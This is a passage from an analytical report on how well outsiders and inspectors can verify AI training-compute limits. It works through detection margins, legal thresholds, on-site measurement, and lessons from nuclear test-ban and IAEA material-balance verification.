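The last row comes from studies in which several laboratories measured the same thing without knowing the expected answer or each other's results. These laboratories disagreed the most. The fields differ in many ways, but one possible explanation is that scientists who know others' results look harder for mistakes when their own result is different. Analysts who know the first estimate of a data center's power may do the same when making the second, which would make the two agree too well.

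Shlyakhter (1994), in *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, proposed a correction based on such records. It assumes that errors follow a normal distribution whose true standard deviation is t times the reported one, where t is random and never below 1. A parameter u measures how far above 1 t tends to be. With u = 0, the overall distribution of errors is normal, and as u rises its tails become much heavier. Laboratory and environmental measurements fit u ≈ 1, while projections of population and energy use fit u ≈ 3. Even at u ≈ 1, a 95% interval has to extend about 3.8 reported standard deviations either side of the estimate, instead of 1.96.

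More information didn't make the forecasters' uncertainty ranges more reliable. US energy projections for 1990 made in 1987 were somewhat more accurate than those made in 1983, but the forecasters had also narrowed their ranges, so the errors were about as large relative to the stated uncertainty as before.

For the illustrative site, u = 1 would widen the 90% interval from 1.645 to about 3.1 standard deviations and raise the factor for training compute from 2.9 to 7.5. With u = 3, the factor would be almost 60. The lower correction is a useful warning, but the higher one seems excessive for a site whose least certain inputs already have wide ranges. Shlyakhter recommends applying the correction only after the standard calculation and stating it clearly, so that readers can undo it.

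Shlyakhter simulated the cancer risk from contaminated soil by multiplying a chain of inputs. Setting u = 1 gave about the same upper bound as multiplying the inputs' upper bounds, which Shlyakhter calls a coincidence. The two methods also nearly agree for the illustrative site, where multiplying the bounds gives a factor of 9.8.

Overconfidence is avoidable. Hammitt and Shlyakhter point to weather forecasters, whose stated probabilities are well calibrated because they forecast similar events repeatedly and soon learn the outcomes. Estimators of AI compute rarely get such feedback, so disclosures like Oracle's are valuable beyond the site they describe.

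### Adding the chance of a structural error

An analyst can account for model errors that the inputs don't cover, such as a misidentified cooling system or a misread unit, by giving them an explicit probability instead of widening every interval. Suppose such a structural error, when it occurs, adds an uncertainty of ×/÷ 10 to the illustrative site's estimate. The simulation then needs one extra random draw to decide whether the error occurs and another to set its size.

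| Chance of a structural error | Interval factor (×/÷) | 90% interval for training compute | Chance of being wrong by more than 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.9 | 1.6e26 to 1.4e27 FLOP | 0.04% |
| 5% | 3.1 | 1.5e26 to 1.5e27 FLOP | 0.7% |
| 10% | 3.4 | 1.4e26 to 1.6e27 FLOP | 1.4% |
| 20% | 4.0 | 1.2e26 to 1.9e27 FLOP | 2.8% |

A 10% chance widens the 90% interval only moderately but makes an error of more than tenfold about 30 times as likely. The 10% is a judgment, though the examples from Fairwater and Wuhu suggest that it isn't unreasonably high.

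A second estimate can help show whether such an error has occurred. Suppose two independent estimates of the illustrative training run each have a 10% chance of a structural error, so there is a 19% chance that at least one is flawed. That chance falls to 11% if their medians are identical, but rises to 53% if the medians differ by a factor of 10 and to 94% if they differ by a factor of 30. Agreement is only mildly reassuring because a flawed estimate can land near a sound one by luck, and it provides no reassurance if both estimates share the flaw.

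## How narrow must an interval be to show that a limit was broken?

The estimate for the illustrative site is 4.8e26 FLOP, almost five times California's threshold of 1e26, with an error of ×/÷ 2.9. Whether that justifies accusing the developer depends on the rates of false accusations and missed violations an inspector will accept.

### The detection margin

To test for violations, an inspector sets an alarm line and raises an alarm if the estimate is above it. Two rates describe how well the test works. The false-alarm rate is the chance that a compliant developer sets off the alarm, and the detection rate is the chance that a violator does.

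The compliant developer who is hardest to clear is one who uses exactly the permitted amount. If the estimate has an interval factor of k, there is a 5% chance that this developer's estimate comes out above the limit times k. Putting the alarm line there fixes the false-alarm rate at 5%. For a violator to set off the alarm 95% of the time, the 5th percentile of the violator's estimate has to reach the same line. That percentile is the true compute divided by k, so:

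true compute ÷ k = limit × k

**detection margin = true compute ÷ limit = k²**

The detection margin is how many times the limit the true value must be before an estimate reliably shows a violation. For training compute, the uncertainties in the illustrative site's five inputs combine to a factor of 2.94, so the margin is 8.6. Adding the uncertainty about algorithms raises the factor to 6.9 and the margin to 48. An outsider enforcing a limit on effective compute could therefore reliably catch only developers who used about 48 times the limit or more.

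Smaller violations still carry some risk for the violator.

| True value ÷ limit | Chance of an alarm, training compute (×/÷ 2.9) | Chance of an alarm, effective compute (×/÷ 6.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 28% | 15% |
| 3 | 51% | 24% |
| 5 | 79% | 39% |
| 10 | 97% | 62% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 95% |

A developer who uses three times the permitted training compute has a roughly even chance of being caught. Whether that risk deters anyone depends on the penalty.

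The 5% and 95% rates are conventions, and an inspector could choose others. In general, the margin is exp((z₁ + z₂)σ), where z₁ and z₂ are the bell-curve values for the two rates. They are 1.645 for 5% or 95%, 1.282 for 10% or 90%, and 0.842 for 20% or 80%.

| False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Margin for training compute | Margin for effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 14 | 107 |
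| 5% | 95% | 8.6 | 48 |
| 10% | 90% | 5.4 | 20 |
| 20% | 80% | 3.0 | 7.3 |

By the same formula, catching an overrun of a factor m at the usual rates requires an interval factor of at most √m, which is 1.41 for a developer at twice the limit and 3.2 for one at ten times the limit. At the illustrative site, neither an exact chip count nor reliable records of the training run would narrow the interval enough to catch an overrun of a factor of 2. The chip count would reduce the factor for training compute only to 2.6, for a margin of about 7, and the records would reduce it to 1.6, for a margin of 2.6.

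All of this assumes that the errors are independent. If the guesses about share, duration and utilization correlate at 0.5, which is probably closer to the truth, the factor for training compute is 4.2 and the margin is about 17.

### How far away the limit is

The margin describes how reliable a test is expected to be before anyone has made an estimate. Once an inspector has an estimate, the probability that this particular site exceeded the limit is more useful.

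Calculating it requires a prior, which is what the inspector believed before seeing the estimate. The simplest choice is a prior that is flat on the logarithm, meaning that the true value was as likely to be between 1e25 and 1e26 as between 1e26 and 1e27. The true value then has a log-normal distribution around the estimate, and:

**chance of exceeding the limit = Φ(ln(estimate ÷ limit) ÷ σ)**

Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a value. For the illustrative site and a limit of 1e26 FLOP, ln(4.8) ÷ 0.656 = 2.39, so the chance that the limit was broken is 99%. For a limit of 1e27, it is 13%. If the limit were 4.8e26, equal to the central estimate, the chance would be 50%.

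The 90% interval, 1.6e26 to 1.4e27 FLOP, is a quick way to check this. The site has at least a 95% chance of having exceeded any limit below that range, and at most a 5% chance of having exceeded any limit above it. If the limit is inside the range, the interval doesn't clearly show whether the site exceeded it.

The site is 99% likely to have broken the limit of 1e26 FLOP, even though its estimate is only 4.8 times over and the margin is 8.6, because the margin applies to the true value, before the estimate exists. If a developer's true compute were 4.8e26 FLOP, the estimate would set off the alarm 77% of the time. The other 23% of the time, it would be too low to do so, and the inspector would have a much weaker case.

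The median estimate of effective compute, 1.45e27, is above a hypothetical limit of 1e27, but the chance that the true value exceeds that limit is only 62%.

When the limit is far from the estimate, the formula overstates certainty. For a limit of 1e25, it gives about two chances in a billion that the site stayed below. That figure isn't credible, because the outsider may have misunderstood the building. With a 10% chance of a structural error of ×/÷ 10, the chance that the site stayed below 1e25 rises to about one in 1,600, and almost all of that probability comes from the possible error. Even this assumes that someone trained a large model there, and a building that only serves customers could be just as big.

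The flat prior is also debatable. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 1e26 FLOP, by the company's own figures, so an inspector might reasonably start from a prior with a median of 1e26 and a 90% range of ×/÷ 10. Combining that prior with the estimate lowers the median to 3.6e26. The chance of having exceeded 1e26 barely changes, at 98%, but the chance of having exceeded 1e27, where the estimate is less decisive, falls from 13% to 4%.

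### What an alarm is worth

How much to trust an alarm depends on how common violations are. If a fraction p of sites violate the limit, and the test has a detection rate d and a false-alarm rate f:

**chance that an alarm is right = pd ÷ (pd + (1 − p)f)**

Suppose an inspector tests 1,000 sites, of which 50 (5%) are violators. With the usual 95% detection rate and 5% false-alarm rate, the test flags on average 47.5 of the violators and 47.5 of the 950 compliant sites, so half of the flagged sites are violators. That share falls to 16% if only 1% of sites are violators and rises to 83% if 20% are.

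That example places every compliant site exactly at the limit and every violator 8.6 times above it. Real sites would be more spread out. If the compliant sites use half of what the limit allows and the violators use twice the limit, the same test flags about 14 violators and 3 compliant sites. About 80% of alarms are then correct, but the test misses 36 of the 50 violators.

A bias in the estimates can raise the false-alarm rate without changing the interval. For example, using the illustrative site's chip density for Huawei's Horinger campus would give an estimate twice the true value. If every estimate in a country were too high by that factor, a developer exactly at the limit would trigger a false alarm 28% of the time instead of 5%.

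### The limits in law

Two of the three main compute limits in current law and proposals don't forbid anything. They decide which developers have extra duties.

| Rule | Limit (FLOP) | What happens above it | Reliably visible from outside above | Time half the illustrative site needs to reach the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft agreement by Scher and colleagues | 1e24 | Training is prohibited | 8.6e24 | 5 hours |
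| EU AI Act | 1e25 | The law presumes "high-impact capabilities" | 8.6e25 | 2 days |
| California's SB 53 | 1e26 | The developer has extra legal obligations | 8.6e26 | 3 weeks |

In the EU, a developer whose model passes 1e25 FLOP must notify the European Commission and may contest the presumption that the model poses a systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). A developer who trained a model with 4.8e26 FLOP and declared it has broken no limit. An outside estimate would mainly help identify large undeclared models, but a satellite image can't show whether the developer sells the model in Europe.

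The draft agreement would be much stricter. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above a limit that half of the illustrative site could reach in an afternoon, and they would require approval and monitoring for smaller runs above 1e22 FLOP. With a ban that low, the inspector needs to know whether a large site does any training from scratch, and an error of ×/÷ 2.9 in the chained estimate of how much it does hardly matters.

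The draft's 16-chip limit for unmonitored sites is easier to check than its limit on training, because checking it doesn't require guessing the share, duration or utilization. For the illustrative site, which has 189,000 H100e, the interval factor is therefore only 1.6 and the margin 2.6. The chip limit also supports the training limit, since 16 H100s at 30% utilization in 8-bit would need more than three years to reach 1e24 FLOP.

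#### What the Commission asks of developers

Developers know far more about their own training runs than outsiders do, and the law holds them to a higher standard of accuracy. In its guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models, the European Commission (2025) accepts any estimation method as long as, in the provider's best judgment, the true figure is within 30% of the reported estimate. It allows this margin partly because developers may have to estimate before training is complete. They must also document their assumptions and the uncertainty.

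The guidelines don't state how often the true value should lie within 30% of the estimate. If 0.7 to 1.3 times the estimate is a 90% interval, the interval factor is √(1.3 ÷ 0.7) = 1.36 and the detection margin is about 1.9. That would be a large improvement on 8.6, but only if the developer is honest.

One of the two methods the Commission describes estimates FLOP from chips, which is the second half of the outsider's chain. In one worked example, the estimate for a model that took 370,000 H100-hours, assuming 50% utilization, is 6.5e23 FLOP. If the true utilization was below 35%, that estimate would be outside the 30% margin. A developer can measure utilization and so should avoid this error, but anyone who has to guess it has little room to be wrong.

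The legal total also includes computation that an estimate of a single run would miss. If a developer generates 100 private training examples with a model and keeps the best 10, the computation for all 100 counts. If a developer merges two models that each took 6e24 FLOP to train, the combined model counts as 1.2e25 FLOP and is over the EU threshold, although neither run was. Failed experiments and tests of the finished model don't count. An outsider who measured all the computation done in a building would therefore still not know the legal total. The Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, prepared for the Commission, points to a need for standardized methods. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any technical standards for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

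The Commission can now follow up a suspicion. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can also demand information from developers, which is probably its most useful power when an estimate is uncertain.

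### Measuring on site

An inspector with access to the chips can skip most of the chain of estimates. In a 2026 experiment, a researcher estimated the FLOP of small training runs on two Nvidia V100 chips, mainly from the chips' power draw and without looking at the code. The researcher calibrated the estimator on some of 88 training setups, tested it on the rest, and compared the results with exact counts from the training software.

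Estimates from power alone had a median error of 12.9%. A small neural network that also used memory activity and the traffic between the two chips reduced this to 10.4%.

If errors are log-normal, a median error converts to an interval factor. Half of a bell curve lies within 0.674 standard deviations of the middle, so a median error of 10.4% corresponds to a log-spread of about 0.104 ÷ 0.674 = 0.154. This gives an interval factor of 1.29 and a detection margin of 1.7. For power alone, the margin is 1.9.

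| Source of the estimate | Interval factor (×/÷) | Detection margin |
|---|---|---|
| Outside estimate of effective compute | 6.9 | 48 |
| Outside estimate of training compute | 2.9 | 8.6 |
| Developer's own estimate, within 30% | 1.36 | 1.9 |
| On-site measurement, two chips | 1.29 | 1.7 |

Workloads designed to mislead the estimator raised the median error to about 25%, and the test used only two old chips, so its results may not hold for a data center with 100,000 new ones. Still, on-site measurement has a large advantage, because the inspector measures what the chips do and does not have to guess the share, the duration or the utilization.

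### The 150-kiloton limit

This problem has come up before in arms control, with better data. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1974, limited underground nuclear weapon tests to a yield of 150 kilotons (kt). The US estimated the yield of Soviet tests from their seismic waves.

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a report for the US Congress, reviewed how well this worked. The usual figure for the error was a factor of two, by which seismologists meant a 95% range. This corresponds to an interval factor of 1.79 at 90%. In 1974 "a factor of two" had meant a 90% range, so the stated accuracy had improved even though the number was the same. The report converts the 1974 figure to about 2.5 at 95%, but a log-normal distribution gives 2.3.

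The table applies the detection margin to the report's error figures.

| Method | Error factor at 95% | Interval factor at 90% | Alarm line for 5% false alarms | Reliably detected above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic, as commonly cited in 1988 | 2 | 1.79 | 268 kt | 480 kt |
| Seismic, with newer methods | 1.5 | 1.41 | 211 kt | 296 kt |
| On-site measurement, or seismic after calibration | 1.3 | 1.25 | 187 kt | 233 kt |

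Even the least precise of these methods was much more precise than an outside estimate of training compute, but it was still not precise enough to prevent a decade of argument.

#### Soviet tests that looked too big

Part of the argument was about a bias in estimates of Soviet yields. Seismologists had worked out the relationship between seismic signals and explosive yield mostly from tests in Nevada, where hot, partly molten rock deep below the site absorbs much of the seismic energy. The main Soviet site, in eastern Kazakhstan, is on old, cold, solid rock that transmits the waves well. A Soviet explosion therefore produced a stronger signal than an American one of the same size, and anyone who used the Nevada relationship without a correction would overestimate the Soviet yield.

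Evernden and Marsh (1987) argued in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* that failure to account properly for these differences had led to incorrect claims of Soviet cheating. The Reagan administration had told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation". According to the Office of Technology Assessment, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet explosions since 1974 could have had central estimates above the 150 kt limit, depending on the method. About as many American tests appeared to exceed the limit under the same method. Statistical studies of all the Soviet tests found a pattern consistent with compliance.

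The mistake resembles using Nvidia's chip density for a Huawei campus. In both cases, the analyst calibrates a method on familiar sites and applies it to a rival's sites, where conditions differ. The resulting error counts against the rival every time, so more observations of the same kind make the false accusation look better supported.

#### Reading the error bars

The argument was also about what the error bars meant. The Defense Department told the Senate that, with a factor-of-two uncertainty, a Soviet test with an estimated yield of 150 kt might really have been 300 kt. The Office of Technology Assessment called this misleading. A 300 kt explosion would have less than one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 kt or below. The chance of all the measurements being that low is about one in 1,600 for two such explosions and one in 64,000 for three.

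Those last two figures assume that the errors are independent. If two estimates share part of their error, with a correlation of 0.5, the chance that both come out at 150 kt or below is roughly one in 200. A cheater would still be unlikely to escape detection, but the chance is about eight times higher than with independent errors.

The report also points out that a country planning to cheat can't exploit random error, because it doesn't know in advance whether the error will help or hurt. A 300 kt test might look like 150 kt or 450 kt. But a country that knows its tests look smaller than they are can rely on that bias.

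This reassurance doesn't carry over well to AI. Much of the uncertainty about a training run exists only for the outsider, because the developer knows the share of the site, the dates and the utilization. Suppose the developer at the illustrative site uses the whole building for 150 days at 40% utilization. Each value is within the outsider's interval, but together they make the run four times larger than the estimate, at 1.9e27 FLOP. The developer can work this out beforehand from published methods. A developer may also need only one large run, while a nuclear weapons program needs many tests, and each gives the other side another chance to notice.

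#### Speeding tickets and on-site measurement

A measured yield slightly above the 150 kt limit did not prove a violation, since about half of all tests at exactly 150 kt would measure higher. The Office of Technology Assessment compared this to enforcing a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, where police don't ticket a driver measured at 58.7 but do ticket one measured above 65. It suggested that, by the same standard, a measurement of about 180 to 190 kt would indicate a likely violation.

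That 185 kt line suits the best method in the table, whose 5% false-alarm line is 187 kt. With a factor-of-two error, about 28% of tests at exactly 150 kt would be measured above 185 kt. Because designers can't predict a weapon's yield exactly, the two governments also agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, though either side could ask for consultations.

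Critics considered this too imprecise. The *Science* article *Test ban compliance* held that remote seismic methods were not accurate enough for effective verification. The alternative was CORRTEX, in which technicians lower a cable into a hole next to the bomb's, and the expanding shock wave crushes the cable. The speed at which the cable shortens gives the yield, with an error factor of about 1.3 for explosions above 50 kt. But CORRTEX required foreign staff and equipment at the test site before each explosion.

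The Office of Technology Assessment thought calibration could make seismic methods about as accurate. If inspectors measured a few explosions on site and compared the results with the seismic signals, most of the geological bias would disappear, and inspectors wouldn't need to attend every later test. In January 1988, American and Soviet scientists visited each other's test sites to prepare such an experiment.

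The two governments eventually agreed on detailed verification protocols that included on-site measurement. On September 25, 1990, the US Senate unanimously consented to ratification of the treaty, 16 years after it was signed, as van der Vink and Paine describe. Better measurement helped to settle the dispute without a change to the limit.

The Office of Technology Assessment was suspicious of how the standard of proof had changed. In 1974, an uncertainty of a factor of two was considered adequate, and that was the best seismology could achieve. By 1988 the standard was a factor of 1.3, and many people believed this was only because CORRTEX could achieve it. The office argued that the standard should depend on how much harm an undetected violation could do.

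### Verdicts and inspections

The same disagreement exists about limits on AI. One view is that intervals this wide make the limits unverifiable. An outside estimate reliably detects only compute use of at least 8.6 times the limit, and a developer who knows the method can stay below that. The conversion from compute to capability equates 8.6 times the compute with about 9 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or seven months of progress at the recent pace of the best models. If a seven-month lead is dangerous, a treaty that depends on satellite estimates could leave complying countries worse off than they would be with no treaty.

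The other view is that a limit can be designed to allow for the error. If a government believes that runs above 1e27 FLOP are dangerous, it can set the legal limit at 1e27 ÷ 8.6 = 1.2e26, so that any dangerous run can be reliably shown to break the limit. But this also prohibits every harmless run between 1.2e26 and 1e27. With on-site measurement and its margin of 1.7, the limit could be about 6e26. Better measurement therefore benefits developers too, because it allows a higher limit for the same level of safety.

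An alarm can also be used only to trigger an inspection. A false alarm then does much less harm, so the inspector can lower the alarm line. For the same 1,000 sites as before, including 50 violators at twice the limit, the table shows how many the outside estimate would flag on average.

| Alarm when the estimate is above | Violators flagged, of 50 | Compliant sites flagged, of 950, if they use half the limit | Compliant sites flagged, of 950, if they use a tenth of the limit |
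|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 × the limit | 14 | 3 | 0 |
| The limit | 43 | 138 | 0 |
| The limit ÷ 2.9 | 50 | 686 | 29 |

With the lowest line, the outside estimate flags practically every violator. The number of sites inspectors must visit depends on how far below the limit the compliant sites are. If most are far below it, inspectors visit about 80 sites and find 50 violators. If most are at half the limit, inspectors have to visit almost three quarters of all sites, so the estimate saves them little work. A measurement as accurate as the two-chip experiment would then distinguish violators from compliant sites almost without error, provided it worked at full scale and against developers who tried to fool it.

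Inspection seems the stronger approach and is closer to what the proposals envisage. Scher and colleagues consider verification practical because frontier AI needs thousands of expensive, specialized chips. They would have inspectors at monitored sites. For the separate problem of finding chips at undeclared sites, they would use power consumption, supply chains and intelligence.

Timing limits what an inspection can achieve. CORRTEX worked only if the cable was in the ground before the explosion, and a power meter can measure a training run only during the run. Satellite estimates of duration often come after the run, when an inspector can only ask for the logs. A rule that relies on inspections therefore needs either meters already in place or records that the developer can't alter.

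## Can the same arithmetic bound compute that nobody has declared?

Every estimate so far has started from a building the analyst knew about. For a building nobody has declared, there is no power figure to multiply. An outsider can instead compare how much computing capacity chip makers have supplied with how much analysts have located:

**unlocated compute = compute supplied − compute located**

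Errors in a difference combine in absolute units, as they do in a sum, which causes trouble when two large totals are close together. Suppose chip makers have supplied 15 million H100e, known to within ±20%, and analysts have located 12 million, known to within ±10%, both at the 90% level. The errors are ±3.0 million and ±1.2 million. If they are independent, the error of the difference is:

√(3.0² + 1.2²) = 3.2 million H100e

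The remainder is therefore 3 million H100e, give or take 3.2 million. Subtraction has turned errors of 20% and 10% into an error of 108%. The interval runs from just below zero to 6.2 million, so it is possible that nothing is missing.

The detection margin here is a fixed amount, about twice the error, rather than a multiple of the limit as it is for a single site. At the usual rates of 5% false alarms and 95% detection, the subtraction would reliably reveal a hidden stock only if it held at least about 6.5 million H100e, or 43% of everything supplied. Revealing one missing site the size of the illustrative one (189,000 H100e) would require reducing the error to about ±95,000 H100e, or 0.6% of the supply.

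In this example, the supply total contributes 86% of the variance. A perfect count of the located chips would still leave an error of ±3.0 million. Perfect supply records would reduce the error to ±1.2 million, which is small enough to show that some chips were missing.

A shared error can make the difference between the two totals more precise. If both totals rely on the same conversion from chips to H100e and their errors correlate at 0.5, the error in the difference falls from ±3.2 million to ±2.6 million. But a mistake that affects both totals equally cancels out, so the difference can't reveal it. Epoch AI bases its figures for xAI's chips on its own analysis of xAI's data centers. If it overlooked a building, its counts of xAI's chips by owner and by location would both be too low, and comparing them would not reveal the missing chips. To avoid this circularity, Epoch AI uses only the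 independent parts of its ownership data when it estimates what is in a data center.

### What a public database leaves out

Epoch AI estimates that its database of AI data centers covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90% interval of 30–79%. Epoch compares the capacity at the listed sites with the total in a separate database of chip sales. That leaves an estimated 54% of capacity unlocated, with a range of 21–70%.

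Most of that gap probably comes from Epoch AI's incomplete coverage. Epoch AI finds sites through news, company announcements, other databases and satellite images, and it generally looks for the largest ones first. Most of its entries are in the United States, and it leaves out most data centers that opened before 2024. It warns that the many sites below 100 MW could add up to a lot of compute. At the illustrative site's chip density, a hundred sites of 50 MW would hold 4.7 million H100e.

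The database's history also shows how much its coverage depends on research effort. When Epoch AI launched it in 2025, it listed 13 large US data centers with about 15% of the world's compute. By September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, it covered 44% across 86 sites. Treating unlisted compute as hidden would imply that the hidden share fell from about 85% to 56%, when the main change was that Epoch AI had studied more sites.

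Many of the unlocated chips also have known owners, so an inspector could ask those companies where the chips are. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* puts the combined share of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at 71% at the end of 2025. If they still held that share a year later, they would own at least 25 of the 54 percentage points that the database hadn't located, even if they owned every located chip.

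Koopmanschap and Barten do the same subtraction by ownership instead of location. Of the 20.2 million AI chips in Epoch AI's data, they count 15.7 million with a named owner. That leaves about 4.5 million, with 1.12 million attributed to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of this too, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

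The bound is weaker than it looks because a 5% error in the total of 20.2 million chips would be about a million chips, as many as the remainder itself. Epoch AI also cautions that its ownership data doesn't capture all chip ownership worldwide.

### A fixed percentage of a growing stock

An accounting error that stays at the same percentage covers more chips every year.

| World stock | 5% error | 1% error | 0.1% error |
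|---|---|---|---|
| 15 million H100e | 750,000 | 150,000 | 15,000 |
| 20 million H100e | 1 million | 200,000 | 20,000 |
| 100 million H100e | 5 million | 1 million | 100,000 |

If the total stock is 20 million H100e, a 1% error is 200,000 H100e, slightly more than the whole illustrative site. A 5% error is a million H100e, which could perform 1e26 FLOP in two days at 30% utilization.

The limits in proposed agreements are much smaller than any of these errors. A million H100e could fill 62,500 clusters at the 16-chip limit in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. Even a registry missing only one chip in a million would omit 20 chips out of 20 million, still more than 16. Other proposals set higher limits, but these are also too low to enforce by subtracting world totals. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, Miotti and colleagues would regulate clusters above 1e17 FLOP/s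 (about 50 H100e at 8-bit speed), and Aguirre would regulate those above 1e18 FLOP/s (about 500 H100e).

Tracking new chips from the factory would stop the error from growing. Suppose an agreement starts with 20 million H100e, of which a million are unaccounted for, and inspectors then follow every new chip to a monitored site. When the stock reaches 100 million, a million H100e are still unaccounted for, but they make up 1% of the total instead of 5%. Koopmanschap and Barten similarly argue that if inspectors could track new chips reliably, they would need to search for hidden capacity only when the agreement begins.

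### Material balances in nuclear safeguards

Nuclear inspectors have used this kind of subtraction for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its *Safeguards Glossary* defines the material unaccounted for (MUF) in an area over a period as:

**MUF = opening inventory + additions − removals − closing inventory**

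If a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 and ships 40, it should have 110 kg left. If inspectors measure 109 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 1 kg. That doesn't show theft, because all four amounts have measurement errors. Combining those errors gives the standard deviation of the MUF, written σMUF, and inspectors judge the MUF against it.

The IAEA's expected error for a complete balance (one standard deviation) ranges from 0.2% at a uranium enrichment plant to 1% at a plant that extracts plutonium from used fuel. These errors are far smaller than those in any estimate of AI compute, but they can still be too large because the amount that matters is small. The agency calls this amount a significant quantity. It is roughly the amount of material that could be enough for a nuclear bomb, and for plutonium it is 8 kg.

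A hypothetical plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium in one balance period has a σMUF of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors typically accept a false-alarm rate of about 1%, which puts the alarm line at 2.33 × 80 = 186 kg. A diversion of 8 kg would raise the chance of an alarm from 1% to only 1.3%. To have a 90% chance of causing an alarm, a diversion would have to be:

(2.33 + 1.28) × 80 = 289 kg

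That is about 36 significant quantities, so the balance alone would be nearly useless for detecting the diversion of one bomb's worth of plutonium. Inspectors would need other evidence, such as seals and cameras.

The IAEA commonly plans its sampling for a detection probability of 20%, 50% or 90%, depending on the case. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the agency's advisers proposed numbers for its original detection goals in 1977 as provisional guidelines, not requirements. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* revisits Miller's argument that the goals should still count as performance criteria for effective safeguards. The paper notes that the goals haven't changed since Miller wrote but no longer apply universally.

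### What carries over to chips

The balance equation works for chips, and in one respect it works better than for plutonium, because chips can be counted. Inspectors have to weigh and sample the plutonium in a processing plant, and the IAEA expects a nonzero MUF for bulk material of this kind. For countable items, the MUF should be exactly zero, and inspectors have to investigate any other result. If a data center's books show 115,000 chips and inspectors count 114,900, they have to find out what happened to the other 100, because measurement uncertainty can't explain the difference.

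Inspectors don't have to check every item, either. The IAEA's formula for the number of items to sample is:

**n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))**

N is the number of items on the list, D is the number of missing items that inspectors want to detect, and β is the chance they accept of finding none of them. Suppose the illustrative site declares 189,000 chips, counting each H100e as one chip, and inspectors want a 90% chance of catching a shortfall. If 1% of the chips are missing, they need to check 231 randomly chosen entries. If 0.1% are missing, they need to check about 2,300. To detect 16 missing chips, they would have to check about 25,300. A small sample can therefore detect a large diversion, but an agreement with a 16-chip limit would need a much larger sample.

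This advantage depends on having a list of individual chips. Epoch AI's public totals are estimates, so for now a world balance of AI compute has wide errors, like a balance of bulk material. If the balance's standard deviation were 1%, as at the plutonium plant, a balance of 20 million H100e would have a 90% chance of revealing a gap only if at least 720,000 H100e were missing. A registry of serial numbers could do much better, provided owners also documented every export and every scrapped chip.

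A fixed threshold like the glossary's 8 kg of plutonium doesn't work for compute. The plutonium figure can stay the same for decades because the amount in a bomb depends on physics, but the amount of compute needed for a dangerous AI model falls as algorithms improve. At Parshall's rate of threefold a year, a capability that takes 90,000 H100e today would take 10,000 in two years, for a run of the same length. A balance that was accurate enough when an agreement began might not stay that way.

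A perfect balance also covers only what has been declared. The IAEA faced this problem in the 1990s, after the discovery of undeclared nuclear material and activities in some countries whose safeguards agreements covered all their nuclear material. In 1993 it began a program to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct, which led to a model agreement with wider powers in 1997. Similarly, counting chips can show that a declared site has everything on its list, but finding an undeclared site takes a search.

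### Searching for undeclared sites

Scher and colleagues would begin with the previous few years of sales records from chip makers, server companies and distributors, backed by mandatory reporting. Satellite and aerial images and electricity data would help find what those records miss. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Thiergart also argue for tracking chips instead of data centers, partly because they doubt that searches can reliably find every worrying data center.

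The best detection figures are for imagery. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a classifier by Joshua Clymer that identified every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5 to 3.2 MW. This supports a detection threshold somewhere near 10 MW, but it doesn't give the probability of detecting a secret site. If the sample had contained 30 large sites and the classifier had found them all, its true miss rate could still be almost 10%. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

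A fixed threshold in megawatts also corresponds to more compute every year as chips become more efficient. At Scher and Thiergart's rate of about 1.6 times a year, computing capacity that needs 10 MW today would need about 4 MW in two years.

Electricity records have a different weakness, which is that they cover many innocent sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. If a test based on power use wrongly flagged 1% of sites, it would produce about 10 false leads among 1,000 data centers above 10 MW, and about 200 among 20,000 above 0.1 MW. Factories and cryptocurrency mines would add more false leads.

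Informants could report a site that analysts wouldn't recognize in satellite images, though a small site has fewer employees who could come forward. Koopmanschap and Barten rate each method at four sizes of site, from 100 to 100,000 H100e, but they don't give an overall probability of detection. They conclude that searches would find most sites of 10,000 H100e if nobody was deliberately hiding them, but they can't rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e. The illustrative site is above that range.

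Combining methods helps only if they fail for different reasons. If imagery, power records and informants each had an independent 50% chance of revealing a site, at least one would succeed 87.5% of the time. If they always succeeded or failed together, the chance would still be 50%. Nobody has measured this dependence for secret data centers. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, is optimistic that there are workable ways to verify agreements and argues that early investment would improve them, but this judgment about feasibility doesn't give the probability of detecting a secret site.

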